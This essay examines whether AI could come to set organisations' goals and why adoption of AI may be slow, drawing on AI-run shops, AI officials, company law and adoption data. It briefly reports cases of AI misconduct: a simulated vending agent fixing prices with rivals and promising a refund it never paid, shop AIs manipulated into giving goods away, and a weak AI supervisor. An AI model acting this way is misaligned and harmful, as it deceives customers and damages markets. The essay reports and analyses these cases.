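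This argument assumes that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. That may be true eventually, but a newcomer would at first have to import chips, robots and the machines that make them, and a handful of countries control the supply of some of these. If those countries agreed to restrict exports, they could delay everyone else for years. Such an agreement would get harder to keep as the profits from breaking it grew. Companies might also be slow to adopt the technology even where it was legal, though Binder thinks this would delay the explosion by only a few years.

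A lack of customers seems less likely to stop growth early on. One commenter on Part 1 asked who would be "buying a car every other day", but Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. Another commenter pointed out, though, that robots could drive down people's wages while the boom drove up prices. Without some way of sharing the proceeds, many people couldn't afford the goods they wanted.

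The owners of the machines could keep the economy growing without those customers. Another reply on the same page compared this to building automated factories on an alien planet, where growth doesn't depend on whether the native animals want the products. Companies and governments might keep expanding because their rivals were. In an example from Part 1, two countries start out equal and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years the first produces about twice as much as the second. A country that preferred to consume more might then feel it had to reinvest more to keep up.

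## Could AI come to set the goals of organisations?

Software already sets many prices and work schedules, and Anthropic estimates that its model Claude leads about a quarter of the company's research and development. In the best-documented cases, people still choose the organisation's goals. Company law in Delaware and the UK requires human directors, but it can't ensure that those directors make many of the decisions.

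### One price, four levels

Suppose a shop in Fort Worth buys washing machines for $500 each and sells them for $700. At the lowest level, somebody carries out a task, such as changing the price on the website. One level up, somebody chooses the means, by working out which price will best meet a target. Above that, somebody sets targets and budgets, such as how much profit washing machines should bring in and how much to spend on delivery. At the top, somebody chooses what the shop is for, which might be to make its owners as rich as possible or to serve a part of the county that has no other shop.

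Many shops would leave the two lower levels to software. Suppose this one sells 240 − 0.2*p* machines a month at a price of *p* dollars, so that at $700 it sells 100 and makes $20,000 after paying the manufacturer $500 for each. The directors tell a pricing program to maximise margin. The program chooses $850, the price that maximises (*p* − 500)(240 − 0.2*p*). The shop then makes $24,500 but sells only 70 machines, losing 30 customers a month, which the directors may never have discussed. If they had told the same program to sell as many machines as it could without making a loss, it would have charged $500 and sold 140.

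A carelessly chosen target can hurt the owners too. If "margin" meant the percentage of each price that the shop keeps, the program would keep raising the price until almost nobody bought a machine. Even a rule that margins must be at least 50% would push the price to $1,000. The shop would then make the same $20,000 profit as at $700, but on only 40 sales, with fewer than half as many customers.

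Now suppose the program also controls delivery. Free delivery to distant farms costs more than it earns, so the program ends it. The directors can restore it at their next meeting if they know about the change. They still have all their formal authority, but the program has decided whom the shop serves. In pursuing a target it didn't choose, it settled a conflict between profit and service that the directors would once have argued about.

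Something like this may have happened at German petrol stations. In a 2024 study, Stephanie Assad and colleagues inferred from price movements that many stations had adopted pricing algorithms around 2017. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted one, which suggests that the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other. The owners presumably wanted the algorithms to raise profits, but they may not have decided to stop competing.

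### Tasks and means

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects, such as an architectural design or an animation. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, with a median time of 11.5 hours and a median cost of $200. AI agents received the same briefs and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's.

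The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the index's projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, a 16-fold rise in 13 months, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. However, the index counts every project equally, and the average project cost $633, more than three times the median. If AI mostly completes the cheaper projects, the ones it completes account for well under 41% of the total cost.

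Each project in the index comes with a written brief, so the index is evidence of how well AI can carry out tasks whose goals are already set. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that required interaction with other people. Clients often work out what they want by discussing a draft with the freelancer, so the index omits the part of freelance work closest to setting goals.

People also seem to set the goals themselves when they work with AI. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used its programming tool, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. People with more expertise in the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction, so knowing what to ask for still mattered.

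A writer at Epoch AI also expects to spend more time on ideas and on managing AI systems as AI improves. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the writer asked Claude Opus 4.5, a model that is now out of date, for a newsletter article on a topic the writer had chosen. After giving it around 40 comments, the writer still preferred to start again from scratch. The writer gave AI an even chance of being able to write such articles by late 2028 or early 2029.

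### A quarter of Anthropic's research

Anthropic's estimate of AI's role in its own research is the most striking evidence that AI is moving beyond choosing how to reach a goal. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the work AI performs. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reports that Claude led 26% of research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% in March. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

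Anthropic's own models did the rating, on a scale that Epoch AI developed. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that AI "leads" rather than "collaborates" when it makes more consequential decisions, such as the direction of the research. Some of the 26% may therefore involve choices about what to study.

There are good reasons not to read this measurement as the share of Anthropic's decisions that Claude makes. A model might overrate a similar model's contribution, or fail to notice that a researcher had settled the important question in conversation the day before. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor these measurements. METR conducted an independent investigation between August and October and published it in November. However, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development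 amid slowdown calls*, note that its main estimate concerned how quickly the models were improving at "well specified tasks", in which somebody has already stated the aim.

Claude may also be getting better at choosing what to do next within a project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Its score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. But Claude was still only choosing how to answer the researcher's question. The figures come from Anthropic's report on automating AI research, *When AI builds itself*. According to State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026), the report also names choosing goals as something Claude still does less well than people.

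People can't supervise this work one decision at a time. Soni reports that about 30,000 AI agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any moment in August, and that an automatic or human check screened each of their actions. The agents took more than a billion decisions that month, and the checks blocked one in 47,000. Spending even one second on each decision would have taken about 1,700 people working full time, so software must do nearly all the screening.

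Computing power is the most important budget in AI research. In a sample week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's research computing went to safety work, compared with 12% of the computing used for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic's managers may have chosen that difference, which would make it an ordinary budget decision. But if it came from thousands of agents choosing what to work on, AI was already deciding how to spend part of the company's research budget.

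### Shops run by AI

Several experiments have given AI a whole small business to run. In the first, which began in 2025, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The Decoder reported that Claudius chose the products and prices, managed the stock and answered customers. Andon Labs, which set up the experiment with Anthropic, did the physical work and secretly acted as the wholesaler. People set the goal in Claudius's instructions, which Willison reproduces in *Project Vend* and which include "Your task is to generate profits from it".

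Claudius lost money. Anthropic's staff talked it into giving discounts and selling tungsten cubes for less than they cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better records and machines in New York and London. By the end of that phase, few weeks made a loss. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to making Claudius follow procedures, such as researching a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price.

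In the second phase, Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, another copy of Claude called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and required margins of at least 50%. Discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects the business made money despite Cash. Cash shared Claudius's weaknesses because both ran on the same model, which is a problem for any plan to have one AI supervise another.

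Both were also bad at telling who had authority over them. One employee persuaded Claudius that a colleague had been elected chief executive, and Anthropic had to reinstate Cash. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked a similar machine into giving away its snacks and a PlayStation 5 (Il Sole 24 Ore).

Andon Labs then gave an AI called Luna a real shop in San Francisco, with a three-year lease and a budget of $100,000. Luna told Sherwood News that it owned the shop and made the strategic decisions, and agreed that "de facto CEO" was a good description. But Luna can't legally own anything, and Andon Labs had made the decision to open a shop. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reported that the shop was losing money by September 2026, although Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* found that its employees were content.

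The latest results come from a Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in.

These losses are weaker evidence against AI managers than they look, because many new shops and cafés lose money under human owners, and nobody ran a comparable human-managed shop alongside. The experiments are better evidence about how AI handles authority. The office machine improved once people imposed rules on it, whereas an AI that can choose almost anything for a shop has more ways to go wrong.

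A more capable AI could also pursue its target too aggressively. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported on a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending business against rivals, with instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It fixed prices with its competitors, which its instructions neither requested nor prohibited, and promised a customer a refund that it never sent.

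### Do people overrule the software?

In August 2026 several news sites reported that Luna had fired a human worker for the first time, an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that someone had to remind Luna of the lateness policy it had written. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people reviewed and carried out the decision (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*).

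Larger employers had gone at least as far years earlier. Documents that The Verge obtained in 2019 showed that Amazon's warehouse software tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from a supervisor, though supervisors could override it. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms, published in 2025, about 90% of American managers said their firm used at least one program to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% across four European countries and 40% in Japan. Many of these programs are simple, so the survey shows how widely firms delegate management tasks to software rather than how much AI decides.

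People overrule such software at widely varying rates. When Poland's job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get, staff changed its answer in 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. In 2022, former employees of RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents, told ProPublica that landlords accepted as many as 90% of its recommendations. RealPage says the figure is much lower.

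A high acceptance rate can mean that the software's recommendations are good or that people have stopped checking them. Mitchell Hoffman and colleagues found some evidence that the recommendations are good in a 2018 study of 15 firms that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation hired workers who left sooner. A firm that wants to keep its staff longer therefore has a reason to restrict its managers' discretion to override the test.

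But some overrides are disagreements about goals. Felipe Caro and Anna Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied managers at the clothing chain Zara, where software recommended clearance prices to maximise revenue. The managers paid more attention to getting rid of stock, and they followed the software's advice more often when it forecast that an item would sell out. After Zara showed managers revenue more prominently, they overrode the software less and revenue rose. Their earlier overrides had come more from pursuing a different goal than from mistakes, and the company brought that goal into line with the software's.

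Zara's head office wanted the revenue, so the change still gave people what they asked for. If an AI had set the target, the same change would have moved goal-setting away from people, even though no one would have lost the power to override.

### AI directors and an AI minister

Companies and governments have given AI systems some impressive titles. Most of these give the system little or no legal power.

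| System | Title | What it may decide | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL, at the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures, 2014 | Board member | Nothing in law, though the firm said it would not invest without VITAL's support | The firm's human directors |
| Tang Yu, at a subsidiary of the Chinese games company NetDragon, 2022 | Rotating chief executive | Whatever the company's managers delegate to it | The company's board |
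| Aiden Insight, at the Abu Dhabi holding company IHC, 2024 | Board observer | Nothing, since it has no vote | The board |
| SKAI, at Kazakhstan's state investment fund Samruk-Kazyna, 2025 | Voting board member | One vote, by the fund's account | The other members, by outvoting it, and the government, which owns the fund |
| Diella, in Albania, 2025 | Minister | Nothing independently of the prime minister | The prime minister and the courts |
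| National AI System, in the United Arab Emirates, 2026 | Advisory member of the cabinet | Nothing, since it only advises | The cabinet |

The partners' promise not to invest without VITAL's recommendation mattered more than its title. Under Hong Kong law it could not be a director, and the firm later described it as an observer. But if the partners kept that promise, a fairly simple program had a veto over the firm's main activity, although they could have dropped the promise at any time.

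SKAI is the most interesting case because the fund announced that SKAI would vote. Its vote could decide a question on which the human members were evenly split. But those members would still have chosen the question, and the state could remove the system if it disliked how the system voted.

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced in September 2025 that Diella, an AI assistant, would be the minister for public procurement and would make government contracts completely free of corruption. Diella had started that year by helping citizens obtain documents on the government's website. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" rather than appointing Diella as an ordinary minister, so Rama answers for whatever Diella does. The opposition called the arrangement unconstitutional.

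A procurement system might still reduce corruption by scoring bids consistently, but the people who choose the scoring rules keep a lot of power. In December 2025, prosecutors put the two heads of the state agency that built Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Whoever controls an AI official can attribute their own decisions to it, and so keep control while appearing to have handed it to the AI.

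### What the law requires

Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. The board manages the company or directs its management, and shareholders can usually vote directors out. UK law is slightly looser. The Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person and allows other companies to fill some of the other seats, but an AI can't be a director because it is not a legal person.

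UK directors must also exercise independent judgement and promote the success of the company for its members. They may take advice from software, but a director who approved its recommendations without thinking would probably breach the duty of independent judgement. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and qualified experts. Whether this protection covers reports from an AI is unsettled, since the law refers to experts as persons.

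None of this requires directors to disagree with software. A board could accept every price and budget an AI proposed for ten years and remain a lawful board, as long as its members could show that they had considered each proposal. Under UK law, a person whose instructions the directors habitually follow is a "shadow director" and owes many of the same duties as they do. An AI is not a person, so it would owe none of these duties even if the directors habitually followed its instructions.

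The highest of the four levels belongs mainly to shareholders. UK shareholders can write a restricted purpose into the company's constitution, and changing it takes a 75% majority. In Delaware, the board has to propose such a change and shareholders have to approve it. Most companies allow themselves any lawful business, so in practice the directors decide what the company is for.

American limited liability companies don't need a board, so they may offer a way to avoid the requirement for human directors. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that someone could create such a company, write an agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then leave it with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept the arrangement, and a legislature could prohibit it if anyone used it on a large scale.

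### Will competition push delegation upwards?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects companies with far fewer workers and far more computers. In *Import AI 455*, he predicts a "machine economy" in which AI-run companies increasingly trade with each other, and he thinks fully autonomous companies may eventually become possible. He estimates a probability of about 60% that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

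Competition could lead companies to let AI set their goals without anybody wanting it, because delegating one level of decisions makes it seem reasonable to delegate the next. Suppose the Fort Worth shop sells 1,000 products and its software reconsiders each price every hour. That makes about 720,000 decisions a month, too many for the directors to approve individually, so they set targets instead. If a rival then lets AI revise its targets daily, a board that meets once a month becomes the slowest part of the business. Directors who override the AI and do worse than the rival will have to explain themselves to shareholders.

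Advertisers can already delegate some decisions to automated services from Google and Meta, which choose which adverts to show and how to divide a budget between audiences. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg described a future version in which a business would state its objective, connect its bank account and leave the rest to Meta. The business would still set the objective and the total budget.

Liability is one reason delegation might stop there, since firms that answer for everything their AI does have a reason to limit what it may decide. When a customer sued Air Canada over wrong advice from its chatbot, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and made Air Canada pay. But liability may lead firms to keep a person signing off on decisions without that person giving them much thought. Delaware also lets companies excuse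 directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, and most large ones do.

Owners have a stronger reason to keep control of top-level goals. A shareholder who wants profit gains nothing from a company that pursues something else, however well. But this protects those goals only as far as owners pay attention. Investment firms vote on behalf of millions of savers, and JPMorgan's asset management arm said in January 2026 that it would replace outside voting advisers with an in-house AI system. If AI advises both the board and the shareholders who are supposed to check the board, human owners could lose track of what both are doing.

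A deeper objection is that choosing ends isn't a skill at which AI can outperform people. A chess program can beat anyone at chess, but that doesn't make it better at deciding whether to play. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra limits her own claim to contests whose results an alien could judge, such as whether somebody had mined some ore or sent an object into space. She expects AI to win these once people have become useless to AI production. An alien couldn't judge whether the Fort Worth shop ought to serve distant farms, so her claim doesn't cover that choice.

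The objection is right about ultimate ends, so rivals can't force a company to adopt an AI's values by showing that those values score higher. It is less reassuring about targets and budgets, because whether 10% growth is achievable, and how much staff turnover it would cause, are questions of fact on which AI could become much better than a board. An owner who isn't sure what they want may also ask an AI to work it out, and accept an answer that sounds like something they would have said.

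Competition can also determine which goals organisations pursue, without anyone deciding that those goals are better. If shops that maximise profit margins drive out shops that serve distant farms, the surviving shops will all maximise margins, whether people or AI set their targets. Human-run markets already work this way, but the effect would matter more with AI if it pursued targets harder and left managers less room to quietly make kinder choices.

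AI therefore seems likely to take over setting targets and budgets in many companies, while people formally keep the power to decide a company's purpose for much longer. How much that power matters depends on whether they use it. If people across the economy each give up a little control in this way, the combined effect could be gradual disempowerment.

### How to tell if goal-setting has moved

Cases where directors and AI disagree would help show whether AI sets a company's targets. An AI's job title would not be good evidence, and neither would frequent agreement, since the directors may have wanted the same targets anyway. A company could record what its directors want before they see the AI's recommendation, then track which it follows when the two differ. If it usually adopted the AI's targets over several years, including when the directors could not say why those targets were better,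 the AI would in practice be setting them, whatever the company's constitution said.

Budgets are another way to test whether AI is setting an organisation's goals. At Anthropic, a useful measure would be the share of research computing that goes to projects no person proposed, and how much of that computing people later take back. At Andon Labs, it would be evidence of goal-setting if Luna decided to stop running a shop and spend the remaining money on something else, and the company let it.

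To reach the top level, AI would have to change an organisation's purpose. For example, a company might abandon its owners' stated aim because an AI recommended a different one, and keep the new aim even when the owners objected. No company is known to have done this. A law allowing an AI to be a director would be a public sign that legislators expected this to happen. Delaware would first have to amend its requirement that directors be natural persons.

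## Why might adoption take decades after the technology works?

American factories took about 40 years to get most of the benefit of electric power, and some researchers expect AI to spread through the economy about as slowly. Others think the industries that make AI will adopt it within a couple of years after it can do the work. The adoption data so far come mostly from offices and software companies, so they are weak evidence about mines or chip factories.

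### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its largest economic effects to take decades. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but argue that better AI doesn't change an economy by itself.

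"AI as Normal Technology" divides technological change into four parts. Invention produces better methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision by a person or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the product's spread through society, which may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. A company can release a model to millions of people in a day, but a hospital that wants to use it still has to rewrite its procedures, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

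The later stages are slow partly because much of what an organisation knows is tacit, so AI may have to learn it separately in each one. Some changes also need many organisations to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century even though the disadvantages of not modernising it are obvious. They also find that AI tends to speed up steps that earlier technology had already made fast, rather than the slow ones. Chip factories fit this pattern well, since machines there already do nearly everything except the jobs that are hard to automate.

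Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most of these still use simple, decades-old statistical formulas, partly because complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. For example, Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had made.

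The sepsis tool is a good reason for hospitals to adopt AI slowly, yet hundreds had installed it before outside researchers published a test of it. Danger slows adoption only where someone can require caution, as the regulator of America's power grids does by requiring certified operators. A mine owner who wants to run driverless trucks on private land faces far fewer such requirements.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the 2025 guide that AI's effects will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". On their view, neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their theory, so only data on adoption and its results can test it.

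They have since given more weight to one exception, self-improving AI. In the guide they argued that even this would run into the same outside obstacles, though they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it arrived. By July 2026, Narayanan was saying in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improving AI. METR's November report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic makes that exception more important than when they first wrote.

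### Why electric motors took so long

Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The economist Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. The shaft had to keep turning even if only one machine was in use, and repairing it could stop a whole floor. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the machines close to the engine, and arranged the machines by how much power they needed.

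The first factory owners to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left the shafts and belts in place. This saved some energy, but the work went on much as before. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in lighter buildings on a single floor, with cranes overhead where the shafts had been. In the 1920s, manufacturing productivity rose by more than 5% a year, and David calculated that about half of the acceleration was linked to the spread of these small motors.

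Waiting was often sensible. Owners had already paid for their steam-powered mills, and few would tear down a working one to get rid of its belts. Many redesigned only when they needed a new building anyway.

This suggests that AI will spread slowly through organisations that add it to their existing way of working. The delay might be short in new factories, which have no old layout to work around. In an economy that had doubled its output, as in Binder's calculations, at least half of the industrial capacity would be new, so the old buildings would matter less each year. AI might also help people redesign factories, which electric motors couldn't do. But somebody would still have to build the first factories that run without people and find out what was wrong with them, and the equivalent experiments with motors took decades.

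### How far firms have got

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, so the average for all other industries must be below a quarter. Use at work is rising gradually.

The Census figure measures how many firms use AI, not how much they use it. A haulage company whose owner drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that runs driverless trucks. Many people can also use AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours involved it.

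McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 37% of companies saw any effect of AI on their operating profit, no more than before. If more firms are using AI but no more of them are profiting, that gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor. But profit can understate a technology's effect, because competition can pass the benefit on to customers. Tractors transformed farming, but much of the gain went to people who bought cheaper food.

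Neither figure is much use for forecasting the AI production stack, because both are averages over all kinds of business, while Cotra's forecast depends mainly on chipmakers, equipment suppliers, mines and power companies. Samsung and TSMC could automate everything they do without changing the Census figure.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens after people adopt AI. Demirer and his colleagues tracked more than 100,000 software developers and compared each one who started using an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

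| What they measured | Multiple of output without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A 180% rise in coding activity, measured by commits, led to only 30% more releases, probably because people still have to review the code and decide when to release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort (*σ* in Jones and Tonetti's model) is 0.25, so the two are poor substitutes.

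A simple example shows how strict this limit is. Let *c* be the amount of code and *h* the amount of human checking, both starting at 1 and equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

(½*c*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If unlimited code took no time to write, output would rise by only 26%. If the programmers then used the saved time for checking, so that *h* doubled, output would be 2.5 times its original level. The 30% rise in releases is much closer to the 26%. As with electric motors, most of the gain in this example comes from reorganising the work.

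The results look even worse when measured by use. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four online stores they examined, but no increase in how much people used new apps during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be bad, or people may not have found them yet.

That last result probably doesn't carry over to chips or steel. People have limited time for new apps, but AI companies want far more chips than they can get. The finding about bottlenecks is more relevant, because making a chip takes more than a thousand steps and the slowest ones limit the whole factory's output. Even so, Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply outside software. They also couldn't measure software that companies write for their own use, which includes much of what AI researchers write.

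Other evidence from software suggests that adoption can be very fast. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced developers slower. When METR (2026) tried to measure the effect again, so many developers refused to work without AI that the results were unreliable and probably underestimated the benefit of AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. A programmer can try a new tool in an afternoon and undo its mistakes, which the manager of a power station can't do.

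### Would the AI industry wait?

Cotra's forecast doesn't require the whole economy to adopt AI quickly. In Planned Obsolescence, she allows at most a couple of years' delay inside the AI industry, because it is keen on new technology and is not a heavily regulated industry selling to consumers. She also expects earlier AI systems to have automated much of the stack by the time AI can do all the work, so companies can quickly fit the newest systems into the same arrangements. This is her best answer to the electrification precedent, because most of the redesign would happen before the final technology arrives. SK hynix's digital twin and State Grid's robot orders are early examples of such preparation.

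Her argument is weaker for power companies and specialised suppliers. Governments can stop AI companies from buying suppliers that automate too slowly. NVIDIA agreed to buy the chip designer Arm in 2020 and gave up in 2022 after regulators in several countries objected. The Dutch government would probably not let an American AI company buy ASML. Companies can sometimes work around a slow supplier instead. Elon Musk's company xAI ran a data centre in Memphis partly on its own gas turbines rather than wait for the utility to supply enough power, but people still had to install and maintain the turbines.

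A delay of a couple of years is therefore plausible for AI companies and perhaps for the largest chipmakers. But AI could not be self-sufficient until every other essential supplier had automated too, including those with little reason to hurry.

Binder argues more generally that AI workers will spread through the economy like skilled people looking for jobs rather than like cars or trains. A firm that hires an engineer doesn't have to redesign its building first, and the engineer learns how the firm works in a few months. Economies can absorb new workers quickly. In 1980, about 125,000 Cubans arrived in Florida, increasing Miami's labour force by 7% within months. The economist David Card found little effect on the wages or unemployment of the workers already there, though other economists dispute this.

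The comparison works only if AI can learn a job the way a new employee does. In January 2026 Cotra noted that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at long-term memory. If they catch up, tacit knowledge becomes much less of an obstacle, because they can acquire it at work as new employees do. If they don't, somebody has to build a product around the AI for each kind of work, which is the slow process that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The disagreement about adoption is therefore partly about what AI will be able to do.

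Binder also argues that slow adoption would only postpone an industrial explosion. That may be right, but the date would still depend on how long adoption took. If AI could do all the work in 2031, Cotra's forecast would be about right if adoption took another five years, and Lee's would be about right if it took 40. Binder calls a few years of delay a "rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when such AI will arrive, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades.

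The two sides also disagree about how quickly AI is spreading now. Binder points out that people have taken up generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults used generative AI, compared with 20% within three years for PCs. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that PCs were expensive and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spent using each technology. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, thinks the current revolution could take a century, partly because society resists change more now than it did in earlier revolutions.

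Narayanan also applies the lesson from software to AI research. Responding to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads, he argued that AI will take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people keep the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks. In that case, automating 100% of tasks still wouldn't bring a sudden change. The speed-up METR found at Anthropic is the best evidence against this. Either the work between tasks slows AI research less than it slows ordinary software development, or Anthropic has reorganised around AI more thoroughly than most companies.

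### The forecasting record

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. They still can't. In 1958, he and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

The best-known forecast about jobs came in 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on those labels and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated, based on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill it required.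 They classed any occupation above 70% as high risk.

In 2023, the United States had about 20 million more jobs than in 2013. This doesn't refute Frey and Osborne, who estimated what could be automated rather than what would be, over a period that runs until 2033. But many readers took their 47% figure as a forecast of job losses, and that forecast has done badly so far.

"The Future of Employment" ranked occupations by their risk of automation, and AI progress has so far run opposite to that ranking. The paper gave application developers about a 4% chance of automation and mathematicians about 5%, compared with 79% for drivers of heavy trucks. AI has since advanced faster in programming and mathematics than in almost anything else, while people still drive nearly all the trucks.

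Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, made a similar mistake about medicine. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016. AI got much better at reading scans, but the hospital found more work for its radiologists.

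Recent forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics have been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict how AI would score on competition problems. They expected about 13% by mid-2022, but a Google model scored 50%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters said about 2% and AI experts about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

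AI has since begun to contribute to research. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four.

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts of what the world would look like in 2026 went wrong in the same way as Frey and Osborne's. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but says that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo has conceded that he got the social effects wrong.

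Narayanan and Kapoor have also made predictions that can be tested. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had discounted an earlier test of this kind because people often give to charity willingly. The new result therefore doesn't strictly refute their prediction about persuasion, but it casts doubt on it.

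Since about 2020, forecasters have tended to predict dates that were too late for tasks a computer can score, and too early for changes that depend on organisations, roads or hospitals. This pattern comes from a few famous cases and does not always hold. Simon and Newell's forecast for chess was far too early, even though it is trivial to check who has won a game.

### From proofs to factories

Whether this pattern continues depends on how much of AI's success at checkable tasks carries over to other work. A program can check a proof or test code in seconds, so AI can attempt millions of problems and learn from each result. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents do research and write papers, and expert reviewers clearly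 rejected the results.

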